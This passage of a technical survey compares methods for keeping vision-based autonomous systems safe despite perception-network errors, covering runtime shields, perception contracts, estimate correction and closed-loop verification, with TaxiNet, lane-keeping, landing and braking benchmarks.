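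PRISM computed the chances of failing, getting stuck and succeeding for runs of up to 30 steps. The sets generally made a crash less likely than a shield that trusts the single estimate. With 95% coverage, the robot rarely got stuck and could complete more runs than this baseline. With 99% or 99.5% coverage, the sets grew, and the robot got stuck very often and completed fewer runs than the baseline. Crashes fell at these settings partly because runs ended early. Scarbro and colleagues list possible reactions to being stuck, such as taking another image, halting, calling an operator or going straight, but treat them as out of scope. Going straight would be a poor choice for TaxiNet, because it takes the aircraft off the edge from `[2][2]` and `[0][1]`.

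### Shielding with a history of estimates

The estimates-only monitor tracks every past command but does not treat estimates as evidence, while the conformal shield uses only the current image. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) uses both the command history and current evidence. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models a system whose state the controller cannot see. The controller receives only observations that depend on the state, and it keeps a *belief*, the probability of each state given all past commands and observations.

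Each step updates the belief twice. The dynamics first carry it forward through the command, which gives a probability $y_s$ for each state $s$. The network then reports an estimate $o$. With $Z(o \mid s)$ for the probability of that report in state $s$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

$$b'_s = \frac{y_s\, Z(o \mid s)}{\sum_j y_j\, Z(o \mid j)}.$$

The monitor lacked this after the gust. Suppose that, with gusts in the model, the belief is 90% for `[1][0]` and 10% for `[2][0]`. According to the rates in the TaxiNet appendix, the network reports `[2][0]` for 40.6% of images taken in that state and 2.4% of images taken in `[1][0]`. A single report of `[2][0]` then raises the belief in that state from 10% to 65%, and the system can act on it.

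The rates in $Z$ are estimated from a finite number of images, so Scarbro and Mangal replace each one with a confidence interval. A set of beliefs can then fit the same history. Computing this set exactly is infeasible because the number of its corners multiplies with every step. Instead, they solve a series of linear optimisation problems at each step to compute an envelope around the set, with a lower and an upper limit for each state's probability. The envelope always contains the true set but may be larger.

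They give a small example with two states and no movement. Before the report, the belief in state 1 lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The report has a probability between 0.7 and 0.9 in state 1, and between 0.2 and 0.4 in state 2. The new belief in state 1 is lowest if the old one was 0.4 and the report has a probability of 0.7 in state 1 and 0.4 in state 2. State 1 then has a weight of $0.4 \cdot 0.7 = 0.28$ and state 2 a weight of $0.6 \cdot 0.4 = 0.24$, so the new belief is

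$$\frac{0.28}{0.28 + 0.24} \approx 0.538.$$

The highest is $27/31 \approx 0.871$. A command that is safe only in state 1 therefore has at least a 0.538 probability of being safe. The shield admits this command if the required probability $\beta$ is 0.5 and blocks it if $\beta$ is 0.6.

The guarantee has two layers. Let $\gamma$ be the least probability that a command on the perfect-perception list keeps the system inside a chosen set of safe states. If the system starts in that set and uses only admitted commands, then, with a confidence chosen in advance that the intervals contain the true rates,

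$$\Pr[\text{safe for } H \text{ steps}] \geq (\beta\gamma)^H.$$

In the experiments $\gamma$ is 1. Over 20 steps, $\beta = 0.95$ gives a bound of 35.8% and $\beta = 0.90$ gives 12.2%.

Scarbro and Mangal tested several shields on a TaxiNet model with 15 working states and one failure state. The controller was a network trained by trial and error to steer using the last ten observations and commands. If the shield rejected the network's command, the system carried out a random command that the shield allowed. The table gives each shield's results over 200 runs of 20 steps, at the threshold where that shield had the fewest failures. The last column covers the runs that neither failed nor got stuck.

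| Shield | Failed | Stuck | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current estimate only | 8.5% | 91.5% | 0% |
| One belief, no intervals | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49.0% |
| 500 sampled beliefs | 26.5% | 26.5% | 47.0% |
| Envelope | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53.0% |

Using history clearly helps, since the shield without it completed no runs at this setting. The advantage of the envelope over the single belief is less certain, because each percentage has a standard error of about three points and choosing the best of nine thresholds favours lucky results. The envelope's failure rate was 25.5% at $\beta = 0.90$ but 34.0% at the stricter $\beta = 0.95$, which suggests that the lower figure was partly due to chance. When Scarbro and Mangal searched the intervals for error rates that cause many failures, the envelope failed in 27.0% of runs and the single belief in 37.5%.

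They also compared these shields with the earlier conformal one, using perception data from the simulated robot. At its safest setting, the conformal shield failed in 12.5% of runs, got stuck in 85.5% and completed 2%. The envelope failed in 32%, got stuck in 46% and completed 22%. With settings chosen to maximize completed runs, the single belief completed 38% and the conformal shield 25%.

The envelope is also two to five orders of magnitude slower to update than a single belief, which takes microseconds. It was impractical for two other test systems, with 82 and 344 states. A version that samples beliefs runs on all the test systems but loses the guarantee, because it can miss the worst belief.

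Confidence intervals account for having too few images but not for poor lighting. In the counts from Watson and colleagues, when a centred aircraft pointed to the right and the network estimated its position correctly, the network also estimated its heading correctly in 98% of bright images and 28% of dark ones. Pooling the images gives 61%, with a 95% interval from about 57% to 66%, which contains neither rate. A shield built on the pooled data would have a guarantee that applied in neither bright nor dark conditions.

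### Correcting the estimate

Instead of blocking a command, the system can also change the estimate and let the controller continue. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* does this by running a perception contract $M$ backward. Instead of the outputs allowed for a true state, the preimage of the contract gives the true states that fit an output $y$:

$$M^{-1}(y) = \{x : y \in M(x)\}.$$

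If the TaxiNet local specifications served as the contract, the estimate `[1][0]` would be consistent with five of the seven reachable actual states, all except `[2][2]` and `[0][1]`. The correction picks the riskiest state in the preimage (the set of actual states consistent with the estimate) and passes it to the controller in place of the network's estimate. If a car's network estimates that the vehicle ahead is 20 metres away and the preimage runs from 12 to 25 metres, the controller acts on 12 metres.

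Under the paper's full definition of a contract, the network's outputs must always lie within the contract, and every output within it must lead to a safe command. If a network met both conditions, the system would be safe without correction. The method is useful when only the first condition holds, so that the contract describes the network's errors, including the dangerous ones. By the theorem, the corrected system then stays safe if the controller is safe under perfect perception and states can be ranked by risk so that any command that is safe in one state is also safe in every state of equal or lower risk.

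Such a ranking is natural for distance, since braking hard enough for a gap of 12 metres is also enough for a gap of 25, but it doesn't work for steering. In TaxiNet, `[2][2]` requires a left turn and `[0][1]` a right turn, so neither can rank as riskier. The paper measures the risk of leaving the lane by the distance from the lane's centre, which has the same problem whenever the preimage includes positions on both sides of the centre.

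The tests used adaptive cruise control and lane keeping in CARLA, a driving simulator, with one network to detect the vehicle ahead and another to detect the lane. Combining three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers gave 54 scenarios. All were safe with perfect perception, but with the networks only the nine in clear weather were safe. In the other 45, the car collided or left its lane. The correction made 33 of these 45 (73%) safe and kept the clear-weather scenarios safe. It increased the average completion time by 2.8% compared with perfect perception.

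In these tests, a network trained on about 5,000 pairs of true states and outputs produced the preimage, which contained the true state 91.2% of the time on test data. The paper attributes all 12 remaining failures to moments when the true state was missing from the preimage. The choice of controller also mattered, since nine of the 12 failures occurred with the same steering method and another method had none in the same weather on the same roads.

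## How else can the tolerable errors of a perception network be specified or checked?

The correction method applies a perception contract in reverse. Such contracts come from research on continuous systems, much of it at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign. Researchers there also study which wrong estimates a system can tolerate, but they start from a particular network's errors and don't divide positions into intervals. Other groups don't write a specification for the network. They try to prove that the whole control loop, including the network itself, is safe, which requires a model of the camera.

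### Perception contracts

Engineers often prove a control system safe with an *invariant*, a set of system states that includes every starting state and no unsafe state, and that the system never leaves. Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, assume that the engineers already have an invariant $\mathit{Inv}$ for the system with perfect perception. A perception contract $PC$ is then a set of pairs of a true value $p$ and an estimate $\hat p$ such that acting on the estimate never breaks the invariant:

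$$PC(p, \hat p) \;\wedge\; \mathit{Inv}(c) \;\wedge\; c \xrightarrow{\;\hat p\;} c' \;\Rightarrow\; \mathit{Inv}(c').$$

Here $c$ is any state of the controller and its surroundings in which the true value is $p$, and $c'$ is the state after the controller acts on $\hat p$. By their theorem, the real system is safe if the network satisfies the contract in every reachable state and the model of the surroundings simulates the real surroundings.

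TaxiNet's local specifications fit this definition. If the invariant is "the aircraft is in one of the seven reachable actual states", the largest possible contract consists of the 39 pairs that the six constraints permit. If the invariant is "the aircraft is in `[1][0]`", the largest contract is the rule with 57 pairs, which looks looser but fails as soon as a gust moves the aircraft. The choice between the two rules therefore depends on the choice of invariant. The automaton method computes its set of states from the model, whereas an engineer has to supply one for a contract.

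A badly chosen invariant can rule out every real network. The main case study of Astorga and colleagues shows how. It concerns a small electric vehicle, simulated with its actual controller code, that keeps to a lane 4 metres wide. Let $y$ be its true distance to the left of the centre line and $\theta$ its true heading to the left, in radians. The network's estimates $d$ and $\psi$ have the opposite sign, so a perfect network outputs $d = -y$ and $\psi = -\theta$. At speed $v$ the controller steers by the angle

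$$\delta = \psi + \arctan(0.45\, d / v),$$

limited to 0.61 radians (35 degrees) either way. After a step of 0.05 seconds the vehicle is at

$$y' = y + 0.05\, v \sin(\theta + \delta), \qquad \theta' = \theta + 0.05\, \tfrac{v}{1.75} \sin\delta.$$

The invariant uses $V(y, \theta) = \sqrt{y^2 + \theta^2}$, which is zero when the vehicle is on the line and aligned with it, and requires

$$V(y', \theta') \le \max(V(y, \theta), \rho).$$

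With $\rho = 0$, $V$ may never grow. A vehicle two centimetres to the right of the line breaks this rule if its network estimates that it is one centimetre to the left, because the controller then steers further right. With $\rho = 1$, $V$ may vary freely below 1. The vehicle starts at most 1.2 metres from the line and 15 degrees off, so $V$ starts at no more than 1.23. The relaxed rule therefore still keeps the vehicle within 1.23 metres of the line, well inside the lane.

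The contract for a single true state can be worked out by hand. Take a vehicle 1 metre left of the line, aligned with it and moving at 2.8 metres per second. The equations give

$$V(y', \theta')^2 = 1 + 0.28 \sin\delta + 0.026 \sin^2\delta,$$

which is at most 1 exactly when $\delta \le 0$. Any estimate is tolerable unless it makes the controller steer left. The network may place the vehicle 2 metres to the left or exactly on the line, but it may not place it 10 centimetres to the right. Half a metre from the line, even the hardest steering leaves $V$ below 1, so with $\rho = 1$ every estimate is tolerable. The TaxiNet automaton gives the same pattern, with no left turn in `[0][0]` and no constraint in `[1][0]`.

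### Learning a contract from the network's errors

One could stop there and use the largest contract for each invariant, as the automaton method in effect does. Astorga and colleagues decided against it because the largest contract may be too complicated to write down in any simple logic. They look for a simple one that includes the errors the network has been seen to make. Their tool, Perceptor, works as follows:

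1. It runs the network on images whose true state is known and collects the pairs of true value and estimate. Pairs that preserve the invariant become positive examples.
2. A learning algorithm builds a decision tree that separates the positive examples from the negative ones without a single mistake. Each test in the tree compares a sum or difference of the variables with a constant.
3. A constraint solver searches for a pair that the tree accepts but that could break the invariant.
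4. If the solver finds one, the pair becomes a negative example and the tool returns to step 2. If it finds none, the tree is the contract.

One of the resulting contracts, for a small region of true states, requires that if $y + \theta + d + \psi \ge 0.163$, then $y + \theta - \psi \ge 0.859$ and $y + \theta + d + \psi < 0.415$; otherwise, $\theta + \psi < 0.132$. The first test adds the position error $y + d$, in metres, to the heading error $\theta + \psi$, in radians. Astorga and colleagues call such trees interpretable but doubt that people could write them. They are harder to put into a requirements document than a list of permitted states.

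The proof in step 3 has an acknowledged gap. Because of rounding, the solver sometimes returns counterexamples that the tree already excludes. If it returns only these, the tool accepts the contract without a strict proof.

For the lane-keeping vehicle, Astorga and colleagues divided the true states into 40 regions and sought a contract for each. The vehicle was unsafe with its network because the network often failed near the lane's edge when the camera faced outward, and the controller then drove the vehicle off the road. This is the same corner of the state space as TaxiNet's `[2][2]`. In such a region the tool learns only from the images on which the vehicle responded safely, so the network is already known to violate the contract there. In a second case study, a robot drives between rows of corn, and the safety property itself includes perception. The robot must not turn more than 30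 degrees, because its camera would then face the plants and the network would fail. For both systems, they report that the contracts identified safe estimates with high precision on new images from complete runs.

They also recommend checking contracts on test tracks that have extra sensors to measure the true position. If every estimate on a dry test drive satisfies the contract, the same estimates would have been good enough at any speed and on any surface that the model covers. Observing only that the vehicle kept to its lane on that drive would show little about wet roads.

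### Lyapunov contracts and the conditions for landing

An invariant guarantees that a system stays away from danger, but it doesn't guarantee that the system returns to where it should be. TaxiNet's local specifications have the same weakness. In *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) replace the invariant with a *Lyapunov function*, a measure of distance from a target region that decreases whenever the system moves while outside that region.

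Write $x$ for the state, $e$ for outside conditions such as light, and $o(x, e)$ for the network's estimate. The system moves according to $\dot x = f(x, o(x, e))$. A Lyapunov perception contract assigns each state a set of estimates $M(x)$ that meets two conditions:

$$o(x, e) \in M(x) \quad \text{for every state } x \text{ and condition } e \text{ in the chosen range},$$

$$\nabla V(x) \cdot f(x, \hat y) \le -W(x) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ and every } \hat y \in M(x).$$

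The function $W$ is positive outside the target region. The first condition, *conformance*, concerns the network. The second, *convergence*, concerns only the equations of motion and the controller, and ensures that the system approaches the target for any estimate in $M(x)$. A larger $M(x)$ makes conformance easier to satisfy but convergence harder.

The algorithm chooses $M(x)$ and the range of conditions together. It samples states and conditions, runs the network, and fits a ball around the typical estimate for each state, large enough to contain a chosen share of the samples. It then splits the state space into small cells and uses the network verification tool CROWN to bound the change in $V$ in each cell. If $V$ might fail to shrink somewhere, the algorithm narrows the range of conditions towards a normal one, such as full light without snow, and starts again. The final range is called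 the *operating design domain*, the conditions the engineers can vouch for.

Li, Ji and colleagues tested this on a simulated aircraft that lands by camera. A network finds key points of the runway in the image, and a geometric calculation turns them into a position. The aircraft starts its approach 2.3 kilometres out at a height of 120 metres, and the target region corresponds to an error below 3.6 metres. They varied ambient light and the sun's angle in one simulator, and light and snow in Google Earth images of Heathrow and O'Hare. The algorithm found a contract and a design domain for both data sets. The domains have irregular shapes, so an unacceptable combination of light and sun angle can lie between two acceptable ones, and a designer who tested only the extremes would miss it.

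The definition of conformance requires the contract to hold for every state and condition, but the algorithm supports this only for a chosen share of samples. To be 99% confident of that share to within one percentage point, it draws $\ln(100) / (2 \cdot 0.01^2) \approx 23{,}000$ samples. If the share is 99% and errors are independent, all 100 estimates in a run stay inside the contract only 37% of the time. The algorithm as printed also fits the ball and measures the share on the same samples, but the inequality behind the confidence level requires the contract to be fixed before the samples are drawn. Measuring the share on a fresh batch of images would fix this.

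The verified condition also guarantees only slow convergence. The study sets $W$ to 0.001 outside the target region. At 10 metres per second the approach lasts about 230 seconds, so the condition guarantees only that $V$ falls by at least 0.23. An aircraft that starts 4 metres off course but correctly aligned has $V = 8$ and has to reach 6.48. It may well get there much faster than the bound requires, but the condition alone doesn't show that it does so before touchdown.

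### Inverse contracts

Earlier perception contracts, beginning with work by Hsieh and others in 2022 on vision-based lane keeping, all mapped true states to estimates. Such a contract has to be reversed for use on board, as in the correction method. *Learning-based Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2023) instead uses a contract that takes the vehicle's own state and the network's estimate and returns a set that should contain the true value.

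The set is an ellipsoid, and a second neural network computes its centre and shape. Training penalises true values that fall outside the ellipsoid and ellipsoids that are too large. Without the second penalty, the network could avoid the first by returning the whole space.

They tested it on a real quadcopter, 36 centimetres across, that had to land on a pad using only its camera to estimate the pad's position. A motion-capture system supplied the true positions for training. On test data, the pad was outside the ellipsoid less than 0.2% of the time. A controller that used the ellipsoid landed safely, while a baseline controller without it failed.

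Sun, Yang and Mitra also prove a bound on how often the ellipsoid misses the true value. Unlike the landing study's bound, theirs accounts for fitting the contract to the data. It includes a term proportional to $12\sqrt{p/N}$, where $p$ is the number of network parameters and $N$ is the number of samples. If the constant of proportionality is one, bringing this term below 1% takes 1.44 million samples per parameter, so in practice the evidence comes from the test result rather than the bound.

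A contract that always holds can be reversed exactly, but error rates can't, because the reversed rates depend on where the vehicle spends its time. TaxiNet reports "centre" for 96.2% of images taken in the centre and 39.8% of those taken on the right. If 90% of images come from the centre and 10% from the right, a report of "centre" is wrong 4.4% of the time. If half come from each, it is wrong 29.3% of the time with the same network. A controller that relies on an inverse contract can therefore invalidate it by steering the vehicle to places that were rare in the training data.

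### Is a fitted contract weaker evidence?

Păsăreanu and colleagues object that this family of methods measures the closeness between the real perception system and its approximation only empirically. This is true, as Astorga and colleagues acknowledge, but the objection applies just as much to local specifications, which developers also have to test on labelled images.

A fitted contract includes the training errors by construction, so only new images can count as evidence for it. The local specifications were computed without using the network, so every labelled image is a fair test, and the constraints stay the same when developers retrain the network. The advantage of contracts is that they use the actual equations of motion, so they avoid the errors that TaxiNet's coarse heading intervals introduce.

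### Replacing the camera with a model

Network verifiers need a condition on the input, which they lack for photographs. A model of the camera supplies one. If a function $g(s, z)$ renders the image for a state $s$ under conditions $z$, the verifier can treat rendering, perception and control as one function whose inputs are a few numbers. The condition on the input is then a range of positions and lighting values.

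Katz and others took this route in 2022 for a taxiing aircraft, according to *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026). They trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) on pictures from the X-Plane simulator. A GAN learns to produce realistic images by training against a second network that learns to detect generated ones. The GAN was too large to verify, so they trained a smaller network to imitate it, then checked 128 by 128 cells of starting positions and headings. Each image had only 8 by 16 grey pixels, or 128 numbers, compared with 216,000 for each of TaxiNet's colour photographs.

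Such a generator takes random numbers as well as the state, and these numbers have no physical meaning. Nobody can therefore tell from a proof for all random numbers between −0.8 and 0.8 which weather it covers. Some researchers instead write a formal model of the perception pipeline, as Santa Cruz and Shoukry did in 2022 for an aircraft landing by camera. A hand-written geometric model can place the runway's edges correctly in the image, but it contains glare and dirt only if somebody adds them.

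Akinwande and colleagues train a renderer, which they call a stochastic world model. The state fixes the geometry of the scene, and each other input is a physical quantity with a stated range, such as the strength of the light. The model has between 29,000 and 231,000 parameters and uses only operations that verifiers can bound. The physical quantities may take any value in their ranges at every step of the analysis, so the proof covers every sequence of bright and dark images, including light that flickers twenty times a second. The analysis may therefore reject a system that is safe in steady light.

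Their main benchmark is a car that must brake for a stationary obstacle. One network estimates the distance from an image of 32 by 32 pixels, and a second chooses how hard to brake. They divide distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second into 10,000 cells. For each cell they first simulate many random runs, and they mark the whole cell unsafe if any run ends in a collision. For the remaining cells they compute a set that contains everywhere the car could go, splitting the problem into smaller parts when the set is too loose. If this fails, they work backward from the collision and check whether the states that could lead to it overlap with the forward set. Backward analysis settled 3,774 of the 6,536 safe cells on the grey images.

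| Camera model | Method | Proved safe | Shown unsafe | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, grey images | Cai and others, 2025 | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| GAN, grey images | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| World model, colour images | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

Only three of the undecided cells in the last row had been analysed. The proofs cover 11.9 seconds, which is enough here because the car comes to rest from its top speed within that time even without braking.

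Most of the unsafe cells would probably be unsafe with any network. Under the benchmark's constants, full braking slows the car by 7.93 metres per second every second, so it needs 57 metres to stop from top speed. If a collision means reaching distance zero, no controller could avoid one in about 32% of the grid, and the procedure found 35% of the grid unsafe.

Network size is the main limit. For the colour result, Akinwande and colleagues replaced the benchmark's perception network, which has 1.73 million parameters, with one that has 98,000. In about ten GPU-hours, the procedure proved 120 cells safe with the small network and ten with the large one. An engineer would still prefer to have the large network in the car, because its distance estimates have an average error of 0.17 metres instead of 0.38.

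### What a proof about rendered images is worth

Akinwande and colleagues state that their guarantees hold for the system with the camera model, and that the model has no formal connection to a real camera. Their renderer was trained on simulated frames and doesn't reproduce even those exactly. It scores 0.823 on a standard measure of structural similarity, where 1 is a perfect match, for unseen colour frames of the braking scene, compared with 0.489 for the GAN.

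An exact match is more than the proof needs, however. The controller never sees the image, only the estimate (and, in the braking system, the true speed). Let $N$ be the perception network and $\mathbb{Z}$ the range of conditions. The verified loop allows, in state $s$, the estimates

$$M(s) = \{N(g(s, z)) : z \in \mathbb{Z}\}.$$

If the estimate from the real camera always lies in $M(s)$, the proof covers every real run, however poor the rendered images look. This $M$ is a perception contract. Developers could test it on labelled photographs, like any other contract, which would be a more direct check than comparing pixels. Akinwande and colleagues do something similar when they plot the network's distance estimates from real simulator frames beside those from rendered ones, but they compare typical values and not the full range.

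So in-loop verification still needs an empirical step, but at a different point. The result also applies to only one set of weights, so engineers have to repeat the proof after retraining, whereas a local specification only has to be tested again.

### Neural agents in uncertain environments

A camera model is unnecessary if the network's input is just a handful of numbers. Research on *neural agents*, which are networks that choose actions directly, studies this case. The environment may respond to an action in several ways. Unlike in the automaton method, the network is fixed and the environment is uncertain.

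Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, extend this work to several agents and to recurrent networks, which carry an internal memory from one step to the next. They specify properties in linear temporal logic, which can express that something always holds, eventually holds, or holds until something else happens. It can also express the requirement that an aircraft always eventually returns to the centre line.

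The method requires the network, the observations and the environment to be piecewise linear, meaning made of finitely many linear pieces. Networks with the common ReLU unit, which replaces negative numbers with zero, have this form. A question about the first $t$ steps then becomes a finite set of linear constraints with some yes-or-no variables, whose number grows in proportion to $t$. Given enough time, a solver can always answer it. For properties without a time limit, Hosseini and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide every case.

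They first try a fast method that tracks only the lowest and highest value of each quantity. A small example of theirs shows how this can fail. A network takes two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ between 0 and 1 and updates its memory $z$ by

$$z_t = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + z_{t-1}\big), \qquad z_0 = 0.$$

The first inner term lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 2. If they are bounded separately, $z$ can grow by 1 at each step, so its bound after three steps is 3. But the first term can reach 1 only if $x_2 = 1$ and $x_1 = 0$, and then the second term is also 1. The second is never smaller than the first, so $z$ stays at 0. The exact method tracks this relationship, and the fast bounds still help it by showing which ReLU units can be treated as linear functions.

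For properties without a time limit, the tool can settle only special cases. It disproves an "eventually" property by finding a run that returns to an earlier state, if the desired event never occurs in the loop, because the run can then repeat for ever. It proves an "always" property by finding an invariant. For a network with two recurrent layers of 16 units each, the tool took 5 to 12 seconds to prove that a cart keeps a pole balanced indefinitely. A network with a single layer of 32 units was much harder to check, and two of its four checks hit the limit of 10,000 seconds. For a simulated moon lander with two layers of 32 units, checks covering ten steps took 396 to 553 seconds, compared with 1,392 to 2,241 for the best earlier method.

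These networks are far smaller than the ones that process images, and the lander observes only five numbers. The real equations of motion contain sines and cosines, which Hosseini and colleagues replace with piecewise linear approximations, so the proofs apply only to these approximations. For a taxiing aircraft, the method would again need a camera model to map position to image. However, it handles memory, which single-image tests of a local specification can't.

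### The methods side by side

The choice between these methods depends largely on what the engineers can model. The research groups overlap, and Mitra and colleagues include researchers who worked on both perception contracts and the automaton method.

| | Automaton method | Perception contracts | Network in the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must be modelled | Controller and dynamics, as finite automata | Controller and dynamics, as equations, with an invariant or Lyapunov function | Controller, dynamics, and the camera or other sensor |
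| Access to the network | None | Its outputs | Its weights |
| Data needed to derive the result | None | Images with known true states | Images with known states and conditions, for a learned camera model; none if the observations are already written as formulas |
| What comes out | A weakest assumption and a permitted set for each actual | A region of tolerable estimates for each true state, sometimes with a range of weather and light; inverse contracts return a region of true values for each estimate | Starting states that are safe, unsafe or undecided, or a verdict on a temporal property |
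| What is proved | The modelled system is safe if every estimate is permitted | The modelled system stays safe, or approaches its target, if every estimate is in the region | This network is safe in the modelled loop |
| What is only tested | Whether the network's estimates are permitted, and whether the automaton matches the vehicle | Whether the network stays in the region, and whether the equations match the vehicle | Whether the camera model and the equations match reality |
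| After retraining the network | Test again | Test again, and fit a new contract if the network fails | Prove again |
| Published scale | 303 possible estimates and 92,709 model states | A landing aircraft with six state variables | A perception network with 98,000 parameters on images of 32 by 32 pixels; recurrent layers of up to 32 units |
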